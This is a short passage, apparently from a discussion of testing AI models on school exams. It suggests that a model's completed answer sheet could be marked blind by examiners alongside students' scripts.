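Students also have to put their answers on paper by filling in an answer sheet, and sometimes by labelling a diagram or drawing a line of best fit. Researchers could ask a model to return an image of the completed answer sheet, mix it with students' scripts, and have examiners mark them all without knowing which one came from the model.
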